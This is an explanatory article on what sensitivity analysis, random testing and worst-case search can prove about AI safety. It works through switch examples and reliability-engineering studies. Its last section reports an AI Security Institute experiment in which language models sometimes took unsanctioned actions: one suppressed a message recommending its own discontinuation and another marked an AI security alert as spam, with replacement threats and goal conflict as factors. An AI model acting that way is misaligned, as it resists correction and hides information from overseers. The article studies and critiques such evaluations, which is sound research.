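# Average-Case Sensitivity Analysis and Worst-Case Search: Which Safety Claims Each Supports

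## Three ways to test a model and the claims they are asked to support

Sensitivity analysis, random perturbation testing and worst-case search are three ways to test how an AI system's behaviour depends on its inputs. Sensitivity analysis divides the variation in a system's output among the inputs that cause it. In random perturbation testing, a tester makes random changes to an input and records how often the system fails or behaves differently. In worst-case search, also called adversarial optimisation, an algorithm or a skilled person looks for an input that makes the system fail.

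Results of random testing and of search are often both called "robustness". In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a guide for evaluators at the US Department of Defense, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) use the word for a model's average performance when noise or blur corrupts its inputs, and also for its performance when an optimisation procedure picks, for each input, the small change most likely to cause an error. They ask evaluators to report both figures, which can differ widely. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add random noise to a neural network's inputs and derive a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on the network's mean squared error. A network can have a small mean error under noise and still be badly wrong on some input that the same noise could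 have produced.

### Failure set, input distribution and worst case

In testing, a system is a function f that takes an input x and returns a behaviour f(x). For an image classifier, x is a picture and f(x) is a label. For a language model, a program that generates text, x is the prompt and anything else that affects the answer, including the random seed that determines the model's random choices. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the same scheme to vehicles and aircraft, where x is a sequence of disturbances over time and f(x) is the course of events that follows. A safety property sorts these outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. One of the survey's examples requires that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

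The failure set F contains every input on which the system behaves in a way the safety claim rules out. It depends only on the system and the definition of failure, so an input can belong to F even if nobody has tried it. An input distribution p describes how likely each input is to arise, in a test or in use. The failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from p is in F, which for a finite set of inputs is the sum of p(x) over all x in F. The worst case over a stated set S is the most harmful behaviour that any input in S produces, however improbable that input is.

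For a classifier, the failure probability and the worst case can both be defined with one function. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) subtracts the score of the right label from the score of the highest-scoring wrong label, which gives the margin, s(x). An input fools the classifier when s(x) ≥ 0. The failure probability, which random testing estimates, is the probability that s(x) ≥ 0 when x is drawn from p. Webb, Rainforth and Teh proposed this quantity in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) as a more informative alternative to a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network has a failure. The worst case over S, which search tries to find, is the largest value of s(x) in S, and S contains a failure exactly when that value is zero or more.

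*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the failure probability is zero if p can produce no failing input. Conversely, a failure probability of zero rules out failing inputs when the inputs are finite in number and each has a nonzero probability. When inputs vary continuously, a single failing point can have probability zero, but an attacker could still find it.

Some published figures mix an average with a worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common definition of worst-case loss:

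E over (x, y) of [ max of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here y is the correct answer for the natural input x, L measures the error, and D measures the distance between x and a changed input x′. The maximum runs over small changes to one input, but the expectation E runs over natural inputs, so a system can score well on this measure while failing completely on a few of those inputs. The maximum is also hard to compute. Carlini and colleagues observe that a few hundred or thousand random samples give a usable average, whereas testers can usually only approximate the worst case. An attack that falls short of the true maximum makes the system look more robust than it is.

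### Five kinds of claim

Safety arguments rest on claims of several kinds, and the kinds assert different things about F, p and S.

- An importance claim holds that one factor matters most: under a stated distribution, it accounts for more of the variation in the output than any other factor does. This can be true of a system that never fails.
- A rate claim holds that failures are rarer than a stated rate r, so that the failure probability under a stated p is below r.
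- An existence claim holds that F has at least one member. One verified example proves it, and no distribution comes into it.
- An absence claim holds that no member of F lies within a stated set S. One counterexample refutes it.
- A comparative claim holds that system A is safer than system B. It has no definite meaning until someone adds the quantity on which A does better and the conditions under which it does so.

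Importance and rate claims are average-case claims because they concern a variance or a frequency under a distribution. An absence claim is a worst-case claim because it applies equally to every input in S.

It is easy to move, without noticing, from claiming that a failure exists to claiming how often it occurs. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) write that "Discovery is not prevalence" in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, a Microsoft paper on testing AI products. A rate claim needs a target population, a sampling procedure, a denominator and an account of how often users meet the relevant conditions. A search aimed at finding failures supplies none of these, but it may still supply all the evidence a decision requires. Palia, Gully and Brooks argue that one verified case in which a model gives usable help towards a chemical weapon can justify restricting access to the model, whatever the rate.

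Many passes can outweigh one failure as evidence about a harm rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a clean benchmark and a single reproduced failure provide equal evidence at a certain harm rate. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of one percent, the clean benchmark provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. But a single failure in S disproves an absence claim about S, regardless of how many passes occur elsewhere in S.

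Absence claims cause the most trouble in regulation. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) compares 21 governance instruments with the evidence verifiers can supply. It argues that the instruments call for assurances, such as those about hidden objectives or catastrophic risk, that behavioural tests cannot verify. Only four of the 21 comparisons rest on a check of the primary legal text, and the paper treats its finding of a widening gap as qualitative. Regardless of the survey, passing tests cannot prove an absence claim unless testers can cover S completely.

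Comparative claims look more modest, but they can also be poorly supported. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One of its examples compares two pairs of contract bid evaluators, one with a human and an AI and the other with two humans. Across 200 synthetic cases, the human-AI pair had an inconsistency rate 0.2% lower, which the paper describes as no worse and slightly better. But 0.2% of 200 cases is less than half a case, which is weak evidence for "slightly better". Consistency is also only a proxy for safety here, because the example has no record of the right decisions, and two evaluators can agree on a bad one.

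### A system of ten switches

A small example shows how much the methods can differ. A system has ten independent switches, each on half the time, and fails only when all ten are on. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely settings causes failure, so the failure probability is 1/1,024, or just under 0.1%. By symmetry, sensitivity analysis ranks all ten switches equally.

One random test passes with probability 1023/1024. The chance that 300 independent tests all pass is (1023/1024)³⁰⁰, or about 0.746, so 300 random tests miss the failure about 75% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester needs a number of tests n large enough that (1023/1024)ⁿ is at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

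n = ln(0.05) / ln(1023/1024) ≈ 3,066.1

and so 3,067 tests. That is about three times the number of settings, because random draws repeat themselves. The same arithmetic in reverse turns a clean result into an upper bound on an unknown failure rate. Rarer failures soon put the method out of reach: for a system that fails once in a billion trials, Carlini and colleagues calculate, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

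Now suppose the tester can search. The switches have no labels, so the tester does not know which position of each one is "on" (a tester who knew would need only one evaluation), but after each trial the tester can read a score, the number of switches that are on. The tester evaluates any starting setting, then flips each switch in turn, checking the score after each flip and flipping the switch back if the score falls. This finds the failure in at most 1 + 10 = 11 evaluations. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, gives the same count, n + 1 evaluations for n switches, for a related score that weights the switches unequally. Better strategies need fewer evaluations when n is large.

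If the tester sees only pass or fail instead of a score, all 1,023 safe settings return the same result, so flipping a switch gives no hint of the right direction. The tester can still visit every setting by flipping one switch at a time, but may need up to 1,024 evaluations to find the failing one. Computer scientists call this problem Needle. Doerr reports that no strategy does better on it than trying settings in random order without repeats, which takes (1,024 + 1)/2 = 512.5 evaluations on average. After 300 evaluations, the probability of having missed the failure is 724/1024, or about 71%, only slightly better than the 75% for plain random testing.

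| Method | Evaluations of the ten-switch system |
|---|---|
| Random tests, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure | 3,067 |
| Search with pass/fail only | 512.5 on average with the best strategy, 1,024 at most |
| Search with a score that counts the switches that are on | 11 at most |

The gap widens quickly as switches are added. With 30 switches, a search with the score needs at most 31 evaluations, while the best possible search without it needs about 537 million on average. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that no hill-climbing or evolutionary method can solve Needle in less than exponential expected time. This is why the choice of score matters so much in practice. Corso and colleagues report that testers looking for collisions commonly use the miss distance, the closest approach between two vehicles, because it shrinks before a crash.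 A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety if its score did not track how close the system was to failing.

"Safer" needs a definition because one system can be safer in ordinary use while another is safer against an attacker. In the ten-switch example, suppose system A has five failing settings, scattered unpredictably, and returns only pass or fail, while system B has one failing setting and exposes the score. Under random use, A fails five times as often as B. But an attacker needs about 171 evaluations on average to break A by trying settings in random order, and at most 11 to break B by following its score.

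Testing 1,024 different settings and finding that all pass would prove an absence claim about a system this small. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) showed how quickly this approach becomes impractical for larger systems, using the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. The circuit has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that tests can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use knowledge of how the mechanism works inside.

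### An old distinction in engineering and security

Extensive testing can miss failures that later occur in ordinary operation, and opponents may look for such failures on purpose. In May 1999 the Remote Agent, an AI controller that NASA was trying out on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, locked up within 24 hours of taking control because two of its tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could trigger. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that more than 300 hours of system-level tests had not produced the fault, which required an unlikely coincidence of timing. In 1997 they had found an error of the same form in another part of the program with a model checker, a tool that works through every possible behaviour of a model of the software. That check covered only the model, a simplified version of the code that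 they had written by hand and had not proved faithful to the original. In security, an opponent can deliberately create the conditions for a failure. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrast "Murphy's" computer, on which things go wrong by accident, with a network whose messages a hostile opponent can alter at will. They describe a security protocol, published in 1982, with a flaw that let the recipient of a message impersonate its sender and that nobody noticed until 1994. How often a failure occurs in ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk from such an opponent, because the opponent chooses the inputs.

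AI systems face both accidents and opponents, so neither an average nor a worst case suits every decision. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI evaluation reports average performance, while the harms that matter most may be rare and severe. It points to nuclear regulators, who require layers of defence and an explicit analysis of uncertainty rather than a good expected outcome. Anyone using a test result should ask which of the five claims it supports, for which inputs, and what further assumptions it needs to bound a quantity that the test did not measure.

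## Variance decomposition: which inputs drive the output

Claims about how important an input is usually rest on the variance of a system's output, which is the average squared distance of the output from its mean. Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides this variance among the inputs. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) calls such methods the reference among practitioners and notes that guidelines in Europe and the United States prescribe sensitivity analysis in regulatory settings such as impact assessment.

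### Splitting the variance

Let Y = f(X₁, …, X_d) be the output of a system with d independent inputs, each with a stated distribution. Any such function with a finite variance is a sum of terms that depend on no inputs, one input, two inputs and so on:

Y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(X₁, …, X_d)

The constant f₀ is the mean of Y. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average of Y over all the other inputs with Xᵢ held fixed, so fᵢ = E[Y | Xᵢ] − f₀ is how much knowing Xᵢ shifts the expected output. The pair term fᵢⱼ is what remains of E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] after subtracting f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ, so it captures the interaction between the two inputs. Terms for larger groups of inputs are defined the same way.

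Each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. The product of two different terms averages to zero as well, because some input appears in only one of them, and averaging over that input first gives zero. (This step needs the inputs to be independent.) Squaring the sum therefore leaves no cross terms, and

Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d

where each V is the variance of the matching term. There are 2ᵈ − 1 of them, too many to report for most systems, so analysts usually report two numbers for each input:

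first-order index of Xᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index of Xᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index, Vᵢ / Var(Y), is the fraction by which the variance of Y would fall, on average, if someone learned the value of Xᵢ. The total index is the fraction that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except Xᵢ. It equals the sum of the variance shares of all terms that include Xᵢ. Both are called Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol.

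Suppose two independent switches are each on half the time, and Y is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The mean of Y is 1/4. The expected output is 1/2 when the first switch is on and 0 when it is off, so f₁ is either 1/4 or −1/4 and V₁ = 1/16. V₂ and V₁₂ are also 1/16. Each switch has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. The total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

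The two indices have different standard uses, which *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) calls factor prioritisation and factor fixing. In factor prioritisation, an analyst who can measure one uncertain input more precisely picks the one with the highest first-order index. In factor fixing, an analyst simplifies the model by fixing inputs with total indices near zero at convenient values. A low first-order index is not enough reason to fix an input, since the input may still affect the output through interactions.

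### The two-matrix estimator

Analysts rarely have a formula for f, so they estimate the indices by running the system. The standard design starts from two tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input. For each input i, the analyst makes a hybrid table by copying A and replacing its column i with column i of B. Each row of the hybrid then differs from the same row of A only in input i. The numerator of the total index is approximately

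(1/2N) Σ [f(row of A) − f(same row of hybrid i)]²

with the sum running over the N rows. This works because half the mean squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance, and each pair of runs consists of two independent draws of Y with every input except Xᵢ held fixed.

The first-order index instead compares hybrid i with table B, which have the same values of input i and independent values of everything else. The average product of their outputs, minus the squared mean of Y, therefore estimates Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]). In *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, Raguet and Marrel (2018) describe this approach, usually called pick-and-freeze, and point out that the number of runs it needs grows with the number of inputs. The analyst runs the system on A, B and d hybrids, which takes N(d + 2) runs. Estimating only the total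 indices takes N(d + 1) runs, because B then supplies columns for the hybrids but is not run.

N often has to be large. In *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2018) used N = 100,000 for a test function with four inputs, which took 600,000 runs. Even so, their estimates of the smallest first-order indices varied between repetitions by more than the indices themselves.

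### The ten switches, and an eleventh

The ten-switch system fails only when all ten switches are on. Let Z equal 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. Z has mean P = 1/1,024 and variance P(1 − P) = 1,023/1,024².

Knowing that one switch is on raises the failure probability to 1/512, and knowing that it is off lowers it to zero. These two values are equally likely, so their variance is 1/1,024², and the first-order index is 1/1,023, or about 0.001. The total index measures the variance that remains, on average, when the other nine positions are known, as a share of the total variance. With probability 1/512 all nine are on, so Z depends on the last switch and has variance 1/4. Otherwise Z is zero. The average remaining variance is therefore 1/2,048, which gives a total index of 512/1,023, or about 0.50.

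The ten first-order indices add up to about 1%, so interactions account for the other 99% of the variance. Holding any one switch off would prevent every failure, even though its first-order index is only 0.001. The index is small because it averages over both positions. Fixing the switch on almost doubles the variance of Z and fixing it off removes the variance entirely, so the average variance stays almost the same.

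Estimating these indices from samples has the same difficulty as random testing. A pair of runs adds to a switch's estimated total index only if the two runs differ in that switch and the other nine switches are on, which happens with probability 1/1,024. With N = 300, the design takes 3,600 runs, and the numerator for any given switch still has a 75% chance of being zero.

Now add an eleventh switch that is also on half the time but doesn't affect failure. It moves an everyday score by 1, and a failure adds 1 to the same score. The eleventh switch contributes 1/4 to the score's variance and failure contributes just under 0.001, so the switch explains 99.6% of the variance.

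| Output | Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure indicator | Each of the ten switches | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Failure indicator | Eleventh switch | 0 | 0 |
| Everyday score | Each of the ten switches | 0.000004 | 0.002 |
| Everyday score | Eleventh switch | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Suppose the analyst fixes every input whose total index on the score is below 0.01. This includes all ten switches that cause the failures. With those switches fixed at "off", the simplified model reproduces 99.6% of the variance but none of the failures. The indices are exact, so this is not due to estimation error.

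Giving failure more weight in the score can make the decomposition reflect it. If a failure adds 100 instead of 1, the everyday switch's share of the variance drops to 2.5%, and each of the other ten switches has a total index of 0.49. But choosing the weight requires knowing about the failure in advance, and a rare enough failure still contributes almost nothing to the variance. With 40 switches in place of the ten and a failure that adds 1,000, the everyday switch explains more than 99.999% of the variance, even though the highest possible score is 1,001. A variance decomposition therefore supports a claim about which inputs drive the variation under the stated distribution, but it does not bound the worst output.

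### Analysing the failure instead of the score

Reliability engineers, who estimate how likely structures and machines are to fail, can reply that the analyst in this example decomposed the wrong output. Raguet and Marrel distinguish two ways of directing the analysis at failures. Target sensitivity analysis measures how much the inputs influence whether a failure occurs, for instance by decomposing the variance of the failure indicator. Conditional sensitivity analysis measures which inputs drive the output among only the cases where the system has failed. In *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss give the example of a river behind a dyke, where an ordinary analysis measures the inputs' influence on the water level and a target analysis measures their influence on whether a flood occurs.

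Target and conditional analysis give opposite answers for the eleven switches. Ten of the switches alone determine whether the system fails. All ten are on in every failure, so the eleventh explains all the remaining variation in the score among failures. Preventing failures therefore needs the target analysis, while limiting the damage once a failure has happened needs the conditional one.

Another form of target analysis compares the inputs of failing runs with those of the other runs. Raguet and Marrel trace it to Spear and Hornberger's 1980 work on environmental models. In the switch example, each of the ten switches is on in every failing run and in about half of the others, while the eleventh is on half the time in both groups. A handful of failing runs would show the pattern, but the analyst has to obtain them first.

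The ranking of inputs can change in realistic models too. Derennes, Morio and Simatos (2019), in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures*, simulated a rocket stage falling back into the ocean and ranked six inputs using indices that compare whole distributions instead of variances. The error in the stage's compass direction at separation had the most influence on how far from the predicted point the stage came down. Failure meant a miss beyond a set distance and had a probability of about 0.00014. The same error had the least influence on whether a failure occurred and on the size of the miss once one had occurred. An engineer trying to prevent failures would therefore have started with the wrong input by relying on the ordinary ranking.

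### As failures grow rarer

Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, apply the two standard uses to the failure indicator. The first-order index shows which input would change the estimated failure probability most if engineers learned its value. A total index near zero marks an input that they can fix without changing that probability. For the eleven switches, the total index correctly leads them to keep the first ten as uncertain inputs and fix the eleventh.

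First-order indices on the failure indicator tend to shrink when failures are rare. A formula that Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, use for their estimates helps to explain this:

first-order index = P / (1 − P) × Var(r(Xᵢ))

Here r(x) is how common the value x is among failures, divided by how common it is overall. For each of the ten switches, r is 2 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off, so the variance of r is 1 and the index is P / (1 − P) = 1/1,023, as before. When P is tiny, the index can be large only if failures are concentrated in very rare values of Xᵢ.

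An input can have a high first-order index even for a rare failure if it can cause the failure almost alone. In one of Derennes and colleagues' test functions, the output is X₁ + X₂², both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and an output above 15 counts as a failure. The probability of failure is only about 0.00012, but the first-order index of X₂ is 0.71. When a failure needs several inputs to coincide, the first-order indices can all be close to zero. In a second model, of a mass on two springs hit by a sudden load, the probability of failure was about 0.00009 and the highest first-order estimate was about 0.03. Derennes and colleagues concluded that no input could cause the failure alone.

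Some of this interaction comes from the failure threshold, not the system. Lemaître and colleagues studied a weighted sum of four independent standard normal inputs, with failure defined as a sum above 16, which has a probability of 0.014. The sum itself has no interactions, so each input contributes to its variance in proportion to its squared weight. But the variance of the failure indicator comes mostly from interactions, since its first-order indices add up to only about 0.31.

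| Weight of the input | Share of the variance of the sum | First-order index on failure | Total index on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 68% | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Il Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern in a sum of three equally important inputs, where the three-way interaction grew as they moved the threshold further into the tail. When the output is a failure indicator, a large interaction share is therefore weak evidence that the parts of a system affect one another.

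Large total indices can also fail to separate the inputs. For a strongly non-linear function of three inputs with a failure probability of about 0.006, Lemaître and colleagues estimated first-order indices below 0.07 and total indices of 0.68, 0.82 and 0.93. They called the method "non-discriminant" in this case. The indices show that an analyst should not fix any of the three inputs, but they give little help in deciding which one to control.

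The other difficulty is the number of runs needed. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that plain random sampling takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs to estimate a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ to within 10%. That means about 100,000 runs for the ten switches, roughly a hundred times the number of settings, and a million for a failure with probability 0.0001. These figures cover only the failure probability, not the indices.

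Engineers reduce the number of runs by using sampling methods that steer towards failures and then reusing the failing runs. They can estimate r without further runs because it compares the inputs of failing runs with a known distribution. Ehre and colleagues tried this on a function of three inputs with a failure probability of about 0.005. Two versions of the pick-and-freeze design took 7.5 million and 2.5 million runs, whereas their method took 40,000 and gave more stable first-order indices.

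The saving is less useful for total indices, because the method then has to estimate how failures are distributed over all inputs but one. In a model of a loaded column with four inputs, the total indices from Ehre and colleagues' method varied between repetitions by 7% to 19% of their value, compared with 1% to 2% for a design that used 12 million runs. They advise against using the method when there are many inputs. This limitation matters because the total index carries most of the information for rare failures with several joint causes.

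### Inputs that depend on each other

This decomposition assumes independent inputs. Suppose two switches are always in the same position, and the output is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. Either switch's position determines the output, so each has a first-order index of 1. Each also has a total index of 0, because no uncertainty remains once the other switch's position is known. The first-order indices add up to 2, so they cannot be shares of the variance. An analyst who fixed every input with a total index of 0 would fix both switches and remove all variation in the output.

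One remedy is to report four indices per input instead of two, as Ehre and colleagues do, to separate an input's influence through the system itself from its influence through correlation with other inputs. Il Idrissi and colleagues instead use Shapley effects, which are based on a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. They imagine learning the inputs one at a time, record how much more of the variance each new input explains, and average this over every possible order. The resulting shares are never negative and add up to 1. In the example of the two linked switches, each switch gets 1/2.

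Shapley effects can assign a share of the output variance to an input that plays no part in the system, because it is correlated with one that does. Il Idrissi and colleagues demonstrate this with an input that does not appear in their model, and they advise analysts to check correlations and remove such inputs beforehand. Analysts also can't tell from the single number given for each input whether its influence comes from interaction or from correlation.

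Estimates can be doubtful too. In Il Idrissi and colleagues' flood model, where floods have a probability of 0.0045, the largest shares went to the river's flow rate (24%) and bed friction (23%). The length of the river stretch received around 12%, which they attribute to interactions, but this is more likely an error of the estimation method, which approximates missing data from similar runs. The length varies by only 10 metres either side of 5,000, which changes the water depth by less than 0.1%, and its only correlation is a weak one with the river's width, which also varies little. Monteiro and colleagues report that methods that estimate from similar runs typically work for fewer than ten inputs. They propose a method for larger numbers of inputs that needs only a set of failing runs, and the same runs also provide an estimate of its error.

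### The choice of ranges

An index depends on the input distribution as well as the system. Suppose each of the ten switches is on 90% of the time instead of 50%, and the eleventh stays as it was. The failure set is the same, but the probability of failure rises to 35%. The eleventh switch's share of the score's variance falls from 99.6% to 52%, and each of the ten now has a total index of 0.07, well above the 0.01 threshold. If the test instead always keeps one of the ten off, the system never fails in the test, and all ten have indices of zero on the score.

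For this reason, Lemaître and colleagues prefer to measure how much altering the distribution of one input changes the failure probability. In their non-linear example with three inputs, moving the mean of the third input from the middle of its range to near either end made failures about eleven times as likely. Unlike a ranking of inputs, such a result points to a part of the input space that leads to failure.

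Analysts may also have reasons to choose convenient input ranges. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's concern that stating input uncertainty honestly can make a model's conclusions too wide to be useful, which tempts modellers to narrow the ranges until the output looks acceptable. They recommend checking whether an analyst has inflated or deflated the input uncertainties before relying on the results.

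### One input at a time

Many published analyses have the more basic fault of using a one-at-a-time design, in which the analyst moves one input up and down while holding the others at baseline, then does the same for the next input. This is adequate for a linear model, where an input's effect is the same everywhere, but in other models it misses any interactions between inputs.

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 2012 to 2017 in 19 fields and kept 280. They classified 34% as one-at-a-time sensitivity analyses and 41% as global ones, which vary the inputs together. The other 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Of the analyses they could classify, 42% were one-at-a-time.

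The share of flawed papers depends on how one treats unclear cases. In 57 papers, the authors had changed one input at a time in a clearly non-linear model. In another 125, either the method or the linearity of the model was unclear. Counting the unclear papers as flawed gives 65%, leaving them out gives 37%, and counting them all as sound gives 20%. The reviewers advocate global methods and acknowledge that they cannot speak for the whole field, but even the lowest figure is high for often-cited papers.

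Such a design can miss the failure in the ten-switch example. An analyst who starts with all switches off makes eleven runs, never has more than one switch on, sees no failure and concludes that no switch has any effect. The design can reach the failure only if the baseline has at least nine switches on, which is true of 11 of the 1,024 possible baselines. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that analysts still use such designs partly because a model is more likely to crash or misbehave when many inputs change together. They regard this as an argument for global designs, which in their experience usually uncover errors in the model.

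## Factor experiments on language models

Researchers can study a language model in a similar way by treating features of its situation, called factors, as the inputs. They choose the factors, run the model many times with new random values for each factor, and estimate how much each one changes the model's behaviour. Varying all the factors together avoids the main weakness of one-at-a-time designs, but the results still depend on which factors the researchers chose and which values they allowed.

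### Twelve factors in eleven environments

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a large experiment of this kind. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that break norms or go against what people intended. They built 11 simulated environments that each gave the model an opportunity for one such action. In one, an assistant that ranks messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter could mark a security alert about an AI as spam. The team registered its research questions in advance and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

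They varied 12 factors independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model that pursues a goal by weighing consequences:

- whether the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages, gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction
- whether humans will review its actions
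- whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything
- whether its written reasoning is private

The six non-strategic factors were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult humans, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag that marks the model's reasoning.

Another language model judged whether each run contained the unsanctioned action. The team then fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of the action, p / (1 − p), where p is its probability:

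ln(odds) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Each Fᵢ is the value of one factor, and cᵢ is its estimated effect. When the team pooled data, they let b differ for each pair of model and environment but kept the effects the same across pairs.

The largest effects came from goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about independence. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary of the study, reports that goal instructions and goal conflict each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. When either had a clear effect in a single model and environment, it raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Whether the action would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences were not strongly driving the behaviour, though they had also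 made this factor less conspicuous than the others.

Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the variation the regression explained. In most of the 17 models with enough data, their share was between 30% and 70%. UK AISI calls the exact split somewhat arbitrary because a different choice of factors could have changed it.

The team also found some evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict, but that evidence depends heavily on one environment, in which a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Failing to send the email counts as unsanctioned, but Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models often asked the user for clarification instead, which may be reasonable. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the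 more capable half of the models.

UK AISI concludes that the results support reading earlier demonstrations of misbehaviour as partly "indicative of genuine misalignment". The paper is more cautious, describing its methods as behaviourist and saying they provide no direct evidence about how the models make decisions. The cautious reading fits the data better, because a goal conflict could increase misbehaviour by giving a model a motive or simply by drawing its attention to the opportunity.

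### Odds ratios and variance shares

An odds ratio measures how much a factor changes the odds of a behaviour, and a variance share measures how much of the observed variation in the behaviour comes from that factor. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. The odds increase about fivefold in the first case and by less than a fifth in the second.

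Suppose a factor is present in half of all runs and multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the rate without it is 50%, the factor raises the rate to 60%, and its first-order index (the share of the variance it explains on its own) is about 1%. If the rate without it is 1%, the factor raises the rate to about 1.5%, and the index is about 0.05%, twenty times smaller for the same odds ratio.

Unlike an odds ratio, a variance share also changes with how often the factor is present. The institute's team included a goal instruction in 89% of runs. At that frequency, the factor that raises the rate from 50% to 60% would account for 0.4% of the variance instead of 1%.

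The roughly even split between strategic and non-strategic factors divides up the improvement in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a regression predicts the data, so it is not a variance share either. The team recorded how much each group of factors improved the log-likelihood, both alone and when added to the other group, and averaged the two. The same game-theory rule underlies Shapley effects. The two shares add up to 100% however much of the behaviour the regression leaves unexplained. In a check on a few model-environment pairs, even a regression with extra factors specific to each environment explained, on average, only about half of what was predictable.

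### Tuning a scenario until it fails

The institute's team studied changes in the rate of misbehaviour because changes can help to separate explanations that a single rate cannot. A model that resists being shut down in a scenario built to provoke resistance may have a tendency towards self-preservation, or it may be one that a carefully built scenario could push into almost anything. Varying only whether the model is under threat helps to tell these explanations apart.

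The absolute rates also partly reflect how hard the researchers worked to produce the behaviour. In the first versions of their environments, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned actions. They rewrote the environments until such actions appeared, sometimes trying around a dozen modifications. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers tune a scenario until it produces a failure and then use the same scenario to estimate what caused it.

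For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs in every scenario, whether or not the scenario includes a threat. A researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario with a threat, runs each ten times and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour. On average, that version shows misbehaviour in about two of its ten runs, or 20%. The researcher then removes the threat, runs the version again and gets a rate of around 5%. The drop is due to regression to the mean, in which an extreme result that is partly luck is usually followed by a more ordinary one, but it makes the threat seem to have quadrupled the rate.

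Rerunning the winning version with the threat still in place would expose this error, but it would not correct for a second one. If small details of a scenario matter, tuning also selects details that happen to work in combination with the threat, and removing the threat can undo their effect.

The institute's team therefore tested each modification on random combinations of the 12 factors, instead of only on the combination most likely to cause misbehaviour, and looked for changes that raised the average rate of misbehaviour. They also picked the models for these tests at random. Some bias may remain, because they more often drew the conditions they expected to cause misbehaviour. Goal conflict was present in 75% of runs, so they tuned the scenarios with more feedback from runs with a conflict than from runs without one. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this but do not consider it a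 major limitation. They also accept that effects measured in environments designed to provoke misbehaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

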